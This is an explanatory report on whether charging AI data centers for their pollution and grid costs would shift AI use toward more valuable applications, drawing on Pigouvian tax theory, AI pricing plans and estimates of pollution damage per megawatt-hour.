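# Would Charging for AI's Environmental and Grid Costs Shift Its Use Toward More Valuable Applications?

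## Externalities, prices and how AI use is sold

Artificial intelligence services such as ChatGPT and Claude run in data centers, buildings full of computer chips that draw electricity day and night. Data center operators pay utilities for this power, but the bill usually leaves out some of the cost. Power plants that burn gas or coal release carbon dioxide, which warms the climate, and other pollutants that harm people living downwind. Utilities also build lines and plants for the demand they expect from data centers. If less demand arrives than they planned for, regulators may let them recover the money from other customers, including households that never use an AI service.

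Economists call such effects externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people other than the buyer and seller. A government can add a missing cost to the price by taxing the activity that causes it, an idea Arthur Pigou set out in 1920. A tax on AI would make computing more expensive, and people would presumably do somewhat less of it. It is harder to predict which uses they would give up. A marketing firm might stop generating hundreds of images that nobody looks at, while a hospital keeps the model that checks its scans. Or the marketing firm might pay the higher price without noticing, while a school cancels its AI tutor.

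Politicians in the United States are already proposing taxes that could have such effects. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) described plans ranging from a tax on AI tokens, the short words or parts of words by which companies meter AI use, to an excise tax on the energy that data centers consume. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, listed taxes on data center electricity and emissions among the options for local, state and federal governments. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, object that people are debating which tax to choose before lawmakers have settled what it is for. The purpose matters because a tax raises the most money when people keep using AI as before, which would be a failure if the tax was meant to change what they use it for.

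### The terms, in one worked example

In a made-up example, an AI company sells a batch of work for $10. The electricity costs $1, and generating it causes an externality, 50 cents' worth of harm to outsiders. Helbling (2010) notes in *What Are Externalities?*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) explainer, that externalities are sometimes tiny, and that large ones are among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy.

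An externality charge, also called a Pigouvian tax, is a tax or fee equal to the external cost of one more unit, here 50 cents a batch. A rate of 20 cents would leave 30 cents of harm unpriced, and a rate of $5 would drive away work worth more than all its costs, pollution included. The right charge therefore still allows some pollution. *Should data centers pay a carbon tax?*, a Slow Boring newsletter article in favor of such a tax, gives the example of a machine that would prevent every cancer in America but need 100 terawatt-hours of new electricity. Almost everyone would want the country to build the power supply, even if much of it burned gas.

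The 50-cent charge first raises costs on the seller's side. Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that reaches the buyer's price, so if the price rises from $10 to $10.40, pass-through is 80 percent. Tax incidence is how the burden is finally divided. Here buyers bear 40 cents and the seller 10, even if a data center operator further up the supply chain sent the whole 50 cents to the treasury. Price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. If a 4 percent rise leads customers to buy 2 percent less, the elasticity is −0.5.

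Supporters of these taxes disagree about whether passing the cost on to consumers is desirable. Slow Boring recommends a carbon tax on data centers partly because, in its account, there would be no consumer-facing price for voters to resent. Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that higher consumer prices are often how a corrective tax works, because buyers then cut back. On which uses survive, Faivre and Cen have the better argument, since users whose prices have not changed have no new reason to drop anything. A tax that stayed with data center owners could still slow construction, and scarcer capacity would raise prices later, but that route is slower and less certain.

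### Who pays for one more use

How an individual uses AI depends largely on the marginal price, which is what they pay for one more unit of use. Two people can spend the same amount on AI in a month and face quite different marginal prices.

Software developers and many businesses reach AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and they pay by the token. In late 2026 Anthropic charged $8 per million tokens sent to Claude Fable 5.2, its model for the most demanding work, and $40 per million tokens the model produced. Prices for its small model, Haiku 5.5, started at 10 cents and 50 cents. At those prices, a job that sends 50,000 tokens and gets 10,000 back costs 80 cents on Fable and one cent on Haiku. A developer facing a higher price can run the job less often, ask for shorter answers or switch to a smaller model, but only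 the first reduces how often the developer uses AI.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin's *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025) works out which price schedules would suit a provider that cannot see what its customers do with their tokens. In their theory, as the Toulouse School of Economics article *How should AI be priced?* (2026) summarizes it, the efficient price of a token equals the provider's cost of processing one more. The plain per-token rate on the API fits a strategy of maximizing total value, which suggests to the economists that providers currently put growth ahead of short-term profit. An externality charge would fit easily into this kind of tariff, which already sets a price per token, because the charge would raise the cost of each additional token.

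Even here, the buyer does not control all of the spending. Many models generate long stretches of intermediate reasoning that customers often pay for without seeing. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (Feng, 2026) compared metered and fixed prices using measurements from a coding benchmark. Even with average charges held equal on a reference workload, the form of billing changed how much computation suppliers used and which customers took the service. Metering can encourage excessive generation, and a fixed price can discourage computation that would have been worth its cost. Some of the response to a charge would therefore come from suppliers changing how long their models reason, even if users' requests stayed the same.

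Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so one more question costs them nothing until they reach their plan's usage limit. They can then wait for the limit to reset or buy usage credits. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Pricing* (2025), a vendor's guide updated in December 2026, lists Claude's individual plans at $20, $100 and $200 a month. According to Anthropic's plan table, the weekly limit on the $100 plan, Max, is five times that on the $20 plan, Pro, and the limit on the $200 plan, Ultra, is ten times Pro's.

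The same model can be free at the margin for one subscriber and metered for another. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Max subscribers may spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable at no extra cost, while Pro subscribers pay for Fable with credits from the start. If a charge raised the price of credits by 4 percent, Pro subscribers would pay more for their next Fable request, while Max subscribers would pay no more until they reached their limit. OpenAI also combines the two systems. On ChatGPT's Pro 500 plan, requests in the fastest mode draw on the plan's allowance first and then on a paid credit balance, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Pro?*.

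The way a provider recovered an externality charge from its subscribers would therefore matter as much as the size of the charge. Suppose it raised a $20 fee to $20.80. A person who asks three questions a week and a person who uses up the allowance every day would both pay an extra 80 cents. Some light users might cancel, but those who stayed would have no reason to drop any particular task. If the provider instead kept the fee at $20 and cut the allowance by 4 percent, the heavy user would have to decide which tasks to give up, and the light user would notice nothing.

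Free chatbots have no fee to raise. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* announced ads in the free version and the cheapest paid plan as a way to keep both available. That plan costs $8 a month, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Introduces Lower-Priced Subscription Tier, Ads Coming Soon* (2026). Most people who use ChatGPT do not subscribe. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* gives 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and a reported 35 million on the Plus or Pro plans. A provider facing higher costs on its free service could show more ads, tighten the limits or switch users to a smaller model, but none of these would charge users for asking another question.

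AI companies also use a great deal of computing for work that no customer buys, such as training new models and running experiments. Each extra hour of chip time still costs the company money, both for electricity and in lost revenue from customers those chips could have served. A charge on power would add to that cost directly.

| Who uses the compute | What they pay | Marginal price |
|---|---|---|
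| Developers and businesses on the API | A rate per token | Positive from the first token |
| Subscribers | A flat monthly fee | Zero up to the limit, then the price of credits |
| Free users | Nothing, though some see ads | Zero up to the limit, then no further use |
| AI companies' own training and research | Chips, buildings and power | The company's own cost of an extra hour of chip time |

The person using an AI system is sometimes not the one who pays for it. When a firm has a metered contract, the firm pays the marginal price of each use, and its employees face no such price unless the firm sets a budget.

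### Taxing electricity and taxing tokens

These differences affect where a government should place the charge. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) calls a token tax a promising way to penalize wasteful use. But the tax is the same on wasted and useful tokens, and it discourages waste only where someone decides token by token whether to continue. It also tracks pollution poorly. A tax of $1 per million output tokens would triple the price of Haiku's output, from 50 cents to $1.50, but raise the price of Fable's by only 2.5 percent. Prices are an imperfect guide to energy use, but a token from Haiku, the smaller model, probably does less damage than one from Fable.

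Faivre and Cen add that a token tax falls mainly on use and misses most of the computing that goes into developing models. An excise tax on data center electricity covers both training and use, and utilities already meter the power. It is weaker at changing users' behavior because the operator pays it, and the cost reaches users only through the prices of computing time and AI services. Operators and AI companies may also offset some of the tax by using less electricity for the same work, for example through shorter answers or more efficient methods, which helps the environment but doesn't change the mix of uses.

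### Value to the buyer and value to everyone

A higher-value use here means one that is worth more per unit of compute, the computing work done by chips. A recipe question might be worth two cents to the person asking and use a tenth of a cent of compute, a value-to-cost ratio of 20. An automated research job might be worth $100 and use $50 of compute, a ratio of 2. By this measure, the recipe question is the better use of the chips, even though it is trivial.

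"Worth" also has two meanings. Private value is the most the user would pay. Social value is the benefit to everyone, including the user, minus harm to others. The earlier batch of work, whose price rises from $10 to $10.40, might have three buyers. A marketing firm would pay up to $12. A doctoral student would pay up to $10.20 to check a public data set, and the published result would be worth $50 to other researchers. A fraudster would pay $30 for scam letters that will cost their victims $500. The charge deters only the student. The average private value of the remaining work rises, but society loses a use worth $60.20 that would have cost $10.50, including pollution.

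The charge in this example priced the pollution correctly, but it did not account for the benefit to other researchers or the harm to the victims. The IMF's *Externalities* uses research as its standard example of a positive externality. Research adds to general knowledge, but the firm that funds it captures only part of the return, so firms do too little of it. Private and social value rank uses in the same order when pollution and grid costs are the only effects on outsiders, but the rankings can differ sharply when the output itself helps or harms people who did not buy it. Willingness to pay also depends on income, so a wealthy firm can pay more for a minor convenience than a poor household can pay for something it badly needs.

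Slow Boring infers that AI is valuable from investors' expectation that data centers will make money, which is evidence about private value. It also points out that extra warming disproportionately harms people in the tropics, and it proposes setting the tax at the social cost of carbon, the estimated worldwide harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide.

### Six links from cost to consequence

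An externality charge can move AI toward more valuable uses, and perhaps make it safer, only if several conditions hold in turn. The made-up batch of work shows how they connect.

1. The uncounted cost has to be of some size. In the example it is 50 cents.
2. It has to matter next to the price of compute. Against $10 it is 5 percent, even though it raises the cost of electricity by half, because electricity is only a tenth of the price.
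3. Sellers have to pass it on. At 80 percent pass-through the buyer sees a rise of 4 percent.
4. Buyers have to respond. With an elasticity of −0.5, use falls by 2 percent.
5. The uses that disappear have to be worth less, privately or socially, than those that remain. Economic theory supplies conditions under which they will be, and the pricing plans described above break some of them.
6. For any gain in safety, the lost or shifted computing has to be computing that contributes to risk.

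The first four links multiply, so a small number at any one limits everything after it. In the example, use would fall by a fifth only if the elasticity were −5. Ordinary price changes could easily hide an effect as small as 2 percent. According to the TSE article, the API price of GPT-4-class models fell by around 90 percent in their first 16 months on the market.

The sixth link does not depend entirely on the fifth. An electricity charge raises the cost of training new models whether or not chatbot users pay more, so it could in principle affect the pace of AI development without changing everyday use. A token tax, by contrast, could trim everyday use without affecting the largest training runs.

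## What economic theory predicts about which uses a charge removes

Economists expect a charge to remove the less worthwhile uses of AI, based on a general argument about industry. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou argued that business owners consider their own return, not society's. If money earns more in steel than in textiles, owners move it into steel until the two returns are equal. This puts a country's resources to their best use as long as owners receive the whole benefit and bear the whole cost. When part of the cost falls on others, too much money flows into the business. Pigou's examples included factory smoke, which raised townspeople's washing and lighting bills, and alcohol, whose makers did not pay for the police and prisons that drinking made necessary. He proposed taxes to correct this, and noted that nearly every country already taxed alcohol.

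The same reasoning applies to a single use of AI that is worth *v* to the user, has a price of *p* and does *e* of harm to outsiders. With no charge, the user goes ahead whenever *v* is greater than *p*. If the government adds a charge equal to *e* and the seller passes all of it on, the user goes ahead only when *v* is greater than *p* + *e*. The charge therefore removes only the uses worth between *p* and *p* + *e*. If the price matches the seller's cost, each of those uses cost more, including the harm to outsiders, than it was worth to the user.

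### Why the cutoff is surplus per kilowatt-hour

A government cannot observe what each use is worth, but it can meter electricity. Suppose it charges *t* for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) and a use takes *k* kilowatt-hours. The price rises by *t* × *k*, and the user carries on if

(*v* − *p*) / *k* > *t*

A use's surplus is what it is worth to the user beyond its price. A charge of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour removes every use whose surplus is less than 10 cents for each kilowatt-hour it consumes. Even a very valuable use can disappear if its price is nearly as high as its worth to the user.

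The figures in the table below are invented, except the electricity for the chat message, which is in line with the 0.24 to 0.34 watt-hours per query that *AI Cap-and-Trade* cites. The charge is a round number, not an estimate of real damage.

| Use | Electricity | Price | Worth to the user | Surplus per kWh | Charge at 10¢ per kWh | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | 0.0003 kWh | 0.2¢ | 2¢ | $60 | 0.003¢ | Continues |
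| Long coding task | 0.5 kWh | $4.00 | $4.03 | 6¢ | 5¢ | Stops |
| Automated spam message | 0.0001 kWh | 0.05¢ | 0.06¢ | $1 | 0.001¢ | Continues |

The charge removes the coding task, which was worth about 200 times as much to its user as the chat message. By Pigou's standard this is the right result, because the task was worth $4.03 but cost $4.05 including its pollution. The spam message survives, and would even if each recipient lost half a cent's worth of time deleting it, because the charge covers only electricity. Stopping the spam would take a charge of $1 per kilowatt-hour, ten times the assumed damage, which would add 50 cents to every coding task and remove many that were worth having.

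The coding task disappears only because the example puts it three cents above break-even. Suppose instead that buyers' valuations of such tasks are spread evenly between $4 and $12. The 5-cent charge would then remove only the tasks worth less than $4.05, or about one in 160. A small charge removes a lot of use only where many users are close to indifferent. This is most likely for automated work that a business keeps expanding until the next unit barely covers its cost. A spammer who adds addresses until that point would have some messages near break-even, and the charge would remove those but not the bulk of the campaign. Estimating how many real uses are near break-even requires market data and usage records.

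### When the survivors are also the socially valuable uses

A charge can make the remaining mix of AI uses better for society only if the price reaches the person deciding whether to use AI. It usually does not on subscriptions and free plans, so theory predicts that those plans contain the most use worth less than its cost, and that a charge would leave much of that use in place.

Once a charge has accounted for pollution, it favors the most socially valuable uses only if private value also reflects social value in other respects. Pigou called scientific research the most important case of benefits to outsiders who don't pay for them, and a charge on electricity does nothing to protect it. *The Economics of Welfare* measures the social return on resources in money, so even an outcome that is ideal by that measure favors people with more to spend.

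Cleaner or smaller substitutes help valuable uses continue under a charge. Suppose a leaner way of running the coding task costs $4.01 and uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours. The user picks the $4.00 version until the charge raises its cost to $4.05 and the leaner one's to $4.02. The user then switches, still comes out a cent ahead, and gets the task done with a fifth of the electricity. Without a leaner version, the charge can cut pollution only by stopping the task.

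### Charging for pollution or for computing

Substitution of this kind depends on what the government taxes. Plott's *Externalities and Corrective Taxes* pointed out that Pigou and later writers had assumed a tax on the factory's product. Except under rather restrictive conditions, the tax should instead fall on whatever does the harm, such as the factory's smoke.

Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf (2001), in *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry Is Not a Tax*, found that in a model economy with plausible numbers, introducing an emissions tax raised welfare by more than twice as much as introducing a tax on the polluting industry's output. Both taxes raise prices and so reduce sales, but only the emissions tax also gives firms a reason to switch fuel or add a filter. The easier it is for firms to replace pollution with other inputs, the more of the possible welfare gain an output tax misses.

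A charge on emissions would give a data center operator reasons to buy cleaner power, install more efficient chips and do less computing. A flat charge on electricity would not reward buying cleaner power, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* criticizes such a tax for penalizing data centers that run on clean energy. The 10-cent charge in the example is therefore accurate only if every kilowatt-hour does the same harm. A tax on computing, measured in chip-hours or operations, would not reward buying cleaner power or using less electricity per operation.

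Emissions are harder to measure than electricity, but a tax can give companies a reason to measure them. Sweden charged large heat and power producers about 40 crowns per kilogram of nitrogen oxides, according to Fullerton and colleagues. Plants without measuring equipment were taxed at an assumed emission rate that was higher than typical, which made the equipment worth buying. A tax on data centers could likewise assume high-emission electricity unless the operator proved otherwise. In *Revisiting the Missed Pigouvian Opportunity of the First Industrial Revolution*, Jiang (2026) proposes a uniform carbon-based tax on AI, partly because carbon is among AI's easiest harms to measure.

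### The objection to taxing an input

Opponents of compute taxes argue that taxing an input raises the price of everything made with it. They rely on a theorem from Diamond and Mirrlees's *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971). The paper concludes that when a government wants to raise and redistribute money but cannot give each person a different lump sum, the best tax system does not tax intermediate goods, the things firms buy from one another to make something else. In the paper's model firms earn no profits, so a tax on steel must raise the price of cars. The government could raise the same money by taxing cars, without pushing carmakers toward worse materials.

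Economist Brian Albrecht applies the theorem to AI in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026). Drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection all use compute, so a tax on it raises the cost of all of them. Albrecht uses a comparison from Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), which likens a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

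The theorem is a much weaker argument against a charge on pollution. Diamond and Mirrlees studied taxes that raise revenue, and the only externalities they considered arise among consumers. When nobody charges for pollution from production, firms pay less for electricity than it costs society, so they already buy too much of it and spend too little on efficient chips. A charge equal to the damage corrects that choice. It will also raise the price of drug discovery, as Albrecht warns, but only by the cost of the harm that drug discovery causes.

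Korinek and Lockwood expect compute taxes to distort investment as long as people remain the main consumers of what the economy produces. They also list taxing negative externalities among the standard lessons of public finance, but add that such taxes raise only limited revenue, and their own analysis sets corrective taxes aside. In *Externalities and production efficiency*, Eskeland starts from the intuition that a government should tax emissions at a rate equal to the damage they do, no matter which activity causes them. On that principle, the charge would apply to all equally dirty electricity, including what steel mills and video-game servers use.

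A general charge would also avoid one of Albrecht's practical objections to taxing compute. Lawmakers who tax compute must decide whether the tax covers a chip rendering a video game or a phone correcting a typo, and lobbyists will fight over every exemption. A charge on all emissions needs no definition of AI, but a charge on AI data centers alone would need one. Albrecht's other practical worry is that a tax only in the United States would push training to Canada or the Gulf states. That worry applies to power charges too, since the emissions would move abroad with the training.

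### Sellers with market power

James Buchanan raised a different difficulty in 1969. A monopolist already charges more than its costs and sells too little. A tax on its pollution raises the price further and cuts sales even more, and the harm from those lost sales can outweigh the benefit of cleaner air.

This could happen with the coding task. The example assumed that the $4.00 price equaled the seller's cost. If serving the task cost the seller only $2.00, its full cost including pollution would be $2.05, while the user valued it at $4.03. By stopping the task, the charge would prevent 5 cents of harm but cause a net loss of $1.98. The seller's markup in this version is 40 times the pollution cost, so the price was already far too high before the charge.

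Hemel (2017), in *Monopoly Power, Political Power, and the Market for Bads*, applies the same idea to antitrust. If a corrective tax on a harmful product is politically impossible, should officials welcome a merger between two of its makers because it will raise prices and reduce consumption? The US Justice Department faced similar questions in 2015, when two large brewers sought to merge.

How much this matters for AI depends on the gap between prices and costs. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes the market for the most advanced models as an oligopoly, which suggests large markups. The pricing theory of Bergemann and colleagues suggests smaller ones, since plain per-token rates are consistent with a strategy of putting growth ahead of short-term profit. *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare* (Goel and Hsieh, 1997) found that a corrective tax can still be useful when the distortion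 from market power is small.

A price above the cost of electricity can also arise without market power. If a provider's chips are all busy, serving one customer means turning away another, and that lost sale is a real cost. If the charge then stops a marginal coding task, another customer uses the chips, and much of the $1.98 is not lost.

Buchanan's objection is also weaker against an emissions charge than against a tax on output. The harm comes from the fall in sales, and a monopolist that avoids the charge by switching to cleaner power does not cause that harm. Market power also does not always call for a lower rate. *Emissions taxes under double-sided environmental externalities* (Baki, Benchekroun and Marrouch, 2024) models a monopoly whose product pollutes both when the firm makes it and when people use it. The best combination taxed the monopoly at the full Pigouvian rate and its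 customers at less than that rate.

### Benefits that spill over

Albrecht takes the case against a compute tax further, arguing that the right rate may be below zero. Pigou's rule also calls for subsidies where an activity benefits outsiders, and Albrecht gives two reasons why compute might qualify. Chipmakers learn from each chip they make, which lowers costs for later buyers. Compute may also be a general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity, that makes possible inventions its suppliers are never paid for. Albrecht makes this argument cautiously, because the learning may stay inside Nvidia, in which case it isn't an externality, and because nobody knows how to design a good subsidy.

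A government can charge for pollution and separately pay for research. The spillovers from drug discovery do not depend on using electricity from coal. Pigou likewise recommended taxes for alcohol and bounties for spreading useful knowledge.

That answer is less convincing if the government never pays the subsidy. A charge alone can stop work that is worth more to society than it costs, like the doctoral student's data check in the earlier example. The charge's net benefit then depends on whether it mostly reduces AI use or mostly makes it cleaner. A general compute tax can only reduce use, which may suit someone who wants less AI for other reasons. An emissions charge can cut pollution without losing the spillover benefits if cleaner power is available at a reasonable price.

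### Fixing the price or fixing the quantity

A government could instead cap data center power use and let the price of permits adjust. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed that a charge and a cap give the same result when the regulator knows all the costs and benefits. If a 10-cent charge would reduce power use to a certain level, a cap at that level would produce a permit price of 10 cents.

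Regulators do not know all the costs, and once they have set a price or a quantity they have to live with it for a while. Weitzman worked out the average advantage of a price over a quantity:

Δ = σ² (*B″* + *C″*) / 2(*C″*)²

The quantity is the amount of cleanup, and σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about what an extra unit of cleanup costs. *C″* is how steeply that cost rises as cleanup increases, and *B″*, which is negative, is how fast the benefit of an extra unit falls. A price is better if the cost of an extra unit rises faster than its benefit falls. A fixed quantity is better if the benefit falls faster, as it might near the point where a river becomes unfit for swimming. Greater uncertainty increases the loss from choosing the wrong one, and forecasts of AI's power demand are very uncertain.

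This rule favors a price for carbon dioxide and a quantity limit for grid strain, the two main harms from data centers. Carbon dioxide builds up over decades, and one year of data center emissions barely changes the total, so the benefit of avoiding each ton is nearly constant. A local grid can absorb another megawatt harmlessly until it has no spare capacity, and then the next one may cause a blackout, so the harm rises sharply at that point. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) shows that the rule also holds for competing jurisdictions acting separately, each of which does best by comparing its own two slopes, as long as their uncertainties are independent.

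The choice between a charge and a cap also affects which uses continue. A charge keeps the cutoff at 10 cents of surplus per kilowatt-hour even if demand changes. Under a cap, a surge in demand might push the permit price to 30 cents, raising the charge on the coding task from 5 cents to 15. People would then give up such tasks worth up to $4.15, including some worth more than their full cost if the harm were still 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

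*AI Cap-and-Trade* proposes a system of this second type. A government would give large AI companies free allowances for the power they use to run models for customers, and training would be exempt. Companies could sell allowances they did not need and buy more if they ran short. Free allowances still discourage power use, because a company that uses an allowance gives up the chance to sell it.

The proposal includes a proof that companies would compute less. In its model, each company weighs better results against cost. Without trading, the company performs (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) operations, where *a* is the cost of each operation and *k* describes how quickly more computing improves results. A permit price of *b* per operation raises that cost to *a* + *b*, as a tax of *b* would. If *k* is 1 and permits add 10 percent to the cost, computing falls by about 5 percent. The size of the fall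 depends on the assumed formula, which always gives a price elasticity between 0 and −1, so the proof is weak evidence of how real companies would respond.

Companies could also save unused allowances for later years, though economists disagree about whether that helps. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, an extension of Weitzman's work, concludes that regulators should allow saving for pollutants that accumulate, such as carbon dioxide. In *Prices or Quantities Can Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, Weitzman (2019) found that a fixed price or a fixed quantity always did better than letting firms save and borrow allowances, in a model where firms learn their future costs well before regulators do.

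The proposal's method of allocating allowances would make it less effective at separating high-value uses from low-value ones. The proof treats each company's allowances as fixed, but the proposed rule multiplies the company's computing output by a benchmark for power per operation, so a company that computes more would receive more allowances. If it exactly matched the benchmark, the new allowances would cover all its extra power, and another coding task would cost it nothing in permits. A company using 10 percent more power than the benchmark would have to buy permits only for the excess, which works out to about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at a permit price of 10 cents. The coding task has a surplus of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, so it would go ahead in either case. Companies would still have good reason to use less power per operation, and the proposal includes free allowances to give them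 less reason to move abroad. However, total computing could keep growing under the cap.

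## Estimates of pollution damage and what charging for it would add to AI's cost

In the invented example, a charge of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour stopped the coding task. A real charge would have to match the harm done by generating the electricity. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) estimates that generating power for US data centers causes about $101 of pollution damage per megawatt-hour (MWh), or 10.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. The estimate covers about 2,800 data centers operating in 2025. Together they used 251 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh each), between 5 and 6 percent of US generation, and caused $24.6 billion of damage. Dividing the damage by the electricity used gives $98 per MWh rather than $101. Muller reports both figures, and the difference is too small to affect anything below.

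### From a building's power draw to dollars of harm

Muller, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated facilities' yearly electricity use from a commercial database that lists the power each one's computing equipment draws. Muller multiplied that power by the hours in a year, by power usage effectiveness (PUE), and by a load factor of 55 percent. PUE is the ratio of a facility's total power to the power its computing equipment uses, so it accounts for cooling and other overhead. The load factor allows for facilities running below capacity. A data center with 100 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.3 would use about 626,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year.

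Muller then estimated the emissions from generating that electricity. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divides the grid into regions, and Muller applied each region's average emission rate to every data center in it. That rate is the total emissions of the region's power plants divided by all the electricity they generated, including output from nuclear plants and wind farms. Most of the emissions data are for 2025, but the figures for directly emitted soot are from 2021, the newest available.

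Muller valued carbon dioxide at about $190 a ton, an estimate of the social cost of carbon that the Biden administration published in 2023. The harm from other pollutants is harder to estimate because it depends on who breathes them. Sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides react in the air to form fine particles, which can travel hundreds of miles. Muller used a model called AP4 to estimate the particle concentration in every county with and without the data centers' emissions. The model then uses each county's population, by age, and its death rate to calculate the additional deaths.

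The model values each death at about $10 million. This figure, called the value of a statistical life, comes from studies of how much people pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying, or accept to slightly increase it. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

Carbon dioxide accounts for $20 billion of the $24.6 billion and local air pollution for the other $4.6 billion. Damage per megawatt-hour varies widely with the power plants nearby. Among the ten states whose data centers cause the most damage, it ranges from $66 in Oregon to $152 in Iowa. It is $92 in Virginia, which has the most data center load of any state. The 100 MW data center would therefore do about $41 million of damage a year in Oregon, $58 million in Virginia and $95 million in Iowa. In six of the ten states, the damage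 per megawatt-hour exceeds the average price that commercial customers pay for the electricity.

A charge that followed these differences would give companies a reason to build in Oregon rather than Iowa.

### How much depends on the value of carbon

Total damage ranges from $10 billion to $33 billion in Muller's sensitivity tests, but part of that range would not change the charge per megawatt-hour. The top figure assumes that data centers run at 75 percent of capacity instead of 55 percent, which raises power use and damage in proportion, so the damage per megawatt-hour stays at $101.

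Two other tests do change the result. With an earlier Biden administration estimate of about $50 a ton for the social cost of carbon, total damage falls to $9.9 billion and damage per megawatt-hour to $40. Much of the difference between $50 and $190 comes from how heavily each estimate discounts harm in future decades. If fine particles are deadlier than Muller's main estimate assumes, the damage from local air pollution more than doubles and total damage per megawatt-hour rises to $126.

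Muller's numbers imply that each megawatt-hour releases about 0.42 tons of carbon dioxide, so every $10 increase in the social cost of carbon adds about $4.20 per MWh to the charge. Different values for the social cost of carbon explain most of the gap between Muller's estimate and an earlier one from the International Monetary Fund. In *Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto Are Surging* (2024), the IMF's Shafik Hebous and Nate Vernon-Lin proposed taxing data center electricity at 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for carbon alone, or 5.2 cents with air pollution, which is $52 per MWh and about half of Muller's figure.

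The two IMF economists instead wanted a tax that would bring emissions into line with global climate goals. They put the carbon price consistent with limiting warming to 2 degrees at $85 a ton by 2030. If the 3.2 cents is based on that price, each megawatt-hour releases about 0.38 tons. Pricing those tons at $190 would give $72 per megawatt-hour, or $92 with the $20 for air pollution. The two estimates therefore imply that the electricity is roughly equally dirty. Hebous and Vernon (2023) had earlier worked on a corrective tax for cryptocurrency mining in *Cryptocarbon*. The IMF rates for miners are higher, at 4.7 and 8.9 cents, because miners tend to use dirtier power.

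*Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which first circulated as *The Unpaid Toll*, gives the best-known estimate of the health cost of air pollution from US data centers: $6.67 billion in 2023. The data centers used 176 TWh of electricity that year, so the cost works out to $38 per MWh, about twice Muller's $18 for air pollution. The estimate excludes climate damage.

Several choices raise the figure. Han and colleagues used the EPA's screening model, COBRA, which includes illnesses such as asthma as well as deaths, while Muller counts only deaths. Their health cost is about $15 million per death, illnesses included. They also included data centers' backup diesel generators, which added $510 million. And they took the midpoint of a low and a high estimate of how deadly fine particles are, which differ substantially. If data center power raised particle levels by 0.01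 micrograms per cubic meter in a county of one million people, where 1 percent of residents die each year, the low estimate would imply 0.64 extra deaths a year and the high one 1.13.

COBRA's baseline emissions reflect the regulations in force in May 2018, and Han and colleagues warn that later changes could introduce substantial uncertainty. Muller's newer power plant data are a better basis for a charge today. Combining Muller's carbon damage with Han and colleagues' health costs would still give only about $118 per MWh, so the disagreement over health costs matters much less than the choice between $50 and $190 for carbon.

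Han and colleagues project that pollution from data centers will have a health cost of $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion in 2028. Nearly all of the increase comes from data centers using more electricity, since the cost per megawatt-hour barely changes. Households in the worst-affected county bear about seven times the national average cost. Several of the hardest-hit counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply power to data centers in neighboring Virginia. A charge would help households in these counties if it led the coal plants to run less or if the government spent the revenue there.

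### Average power and the next megawatt-hour

An externality charge should equal the harm from one more unit, which can differ widely from the average harm per unit. Suppose a grid gets half its electricity from nuclear plants and half from gas plants that emit 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per MWh, for an average of 0.2 tons. If the nuclear plants are already running at full capacity, the gas plants must supply any new data center, and each additional MWh releases 0.4 tons. At $190 a ton, the right carbon charge would be $76 per MWh, twice the $38 calculated from the average.

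Muller uses averages on the assumption that data centers are ordinary load, served mostly by plants that run around the clock. Data centers do draw power steadily, but the nuclear plants in this example would have run anyway, and a data center that takes their output leaves other customers to rely on gas. The error can be larger where coal plants meet the added demand, since they emit roughly one ton of CO2 per MWh, which makes the carbon damage about $190 per MWh. The average can also overstate the harm. In a region with many old coal plants, for example, a new data center might lead a developer to build a wind farm.

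Over several years, what companies build to meet the demand matters more. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), from an advocacy group, counts 177 gigawatts (GW) of planned gas plants dedicated to data centers and another 200 GW of fossil fuel plants being built for the grid, in large part because of data centers. The group expects renewables to supply less than 20 percent of the energy from the dedicated projects by 2032. Regional averages miss these plants. Han and colleagues considered on-site generation too limited to change their national figures, but that judgment will be harder to defend if companies build much of the planned capacity.

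Switching to new gas plants may make little difference to Muller's result for carbon, because an efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 tons per MWh, close to the current average of 0.42. Methane leaking from wells and pipelines would add to the damage, but Muller counts only emissions from the power plant itself. Local pollution is much less predictable, since it depends on the plant's filters and how many people live nearby. In Memphis, nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in neighborhoods near xAI's Colossus 1 data center after the company installed gas turbines, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI.

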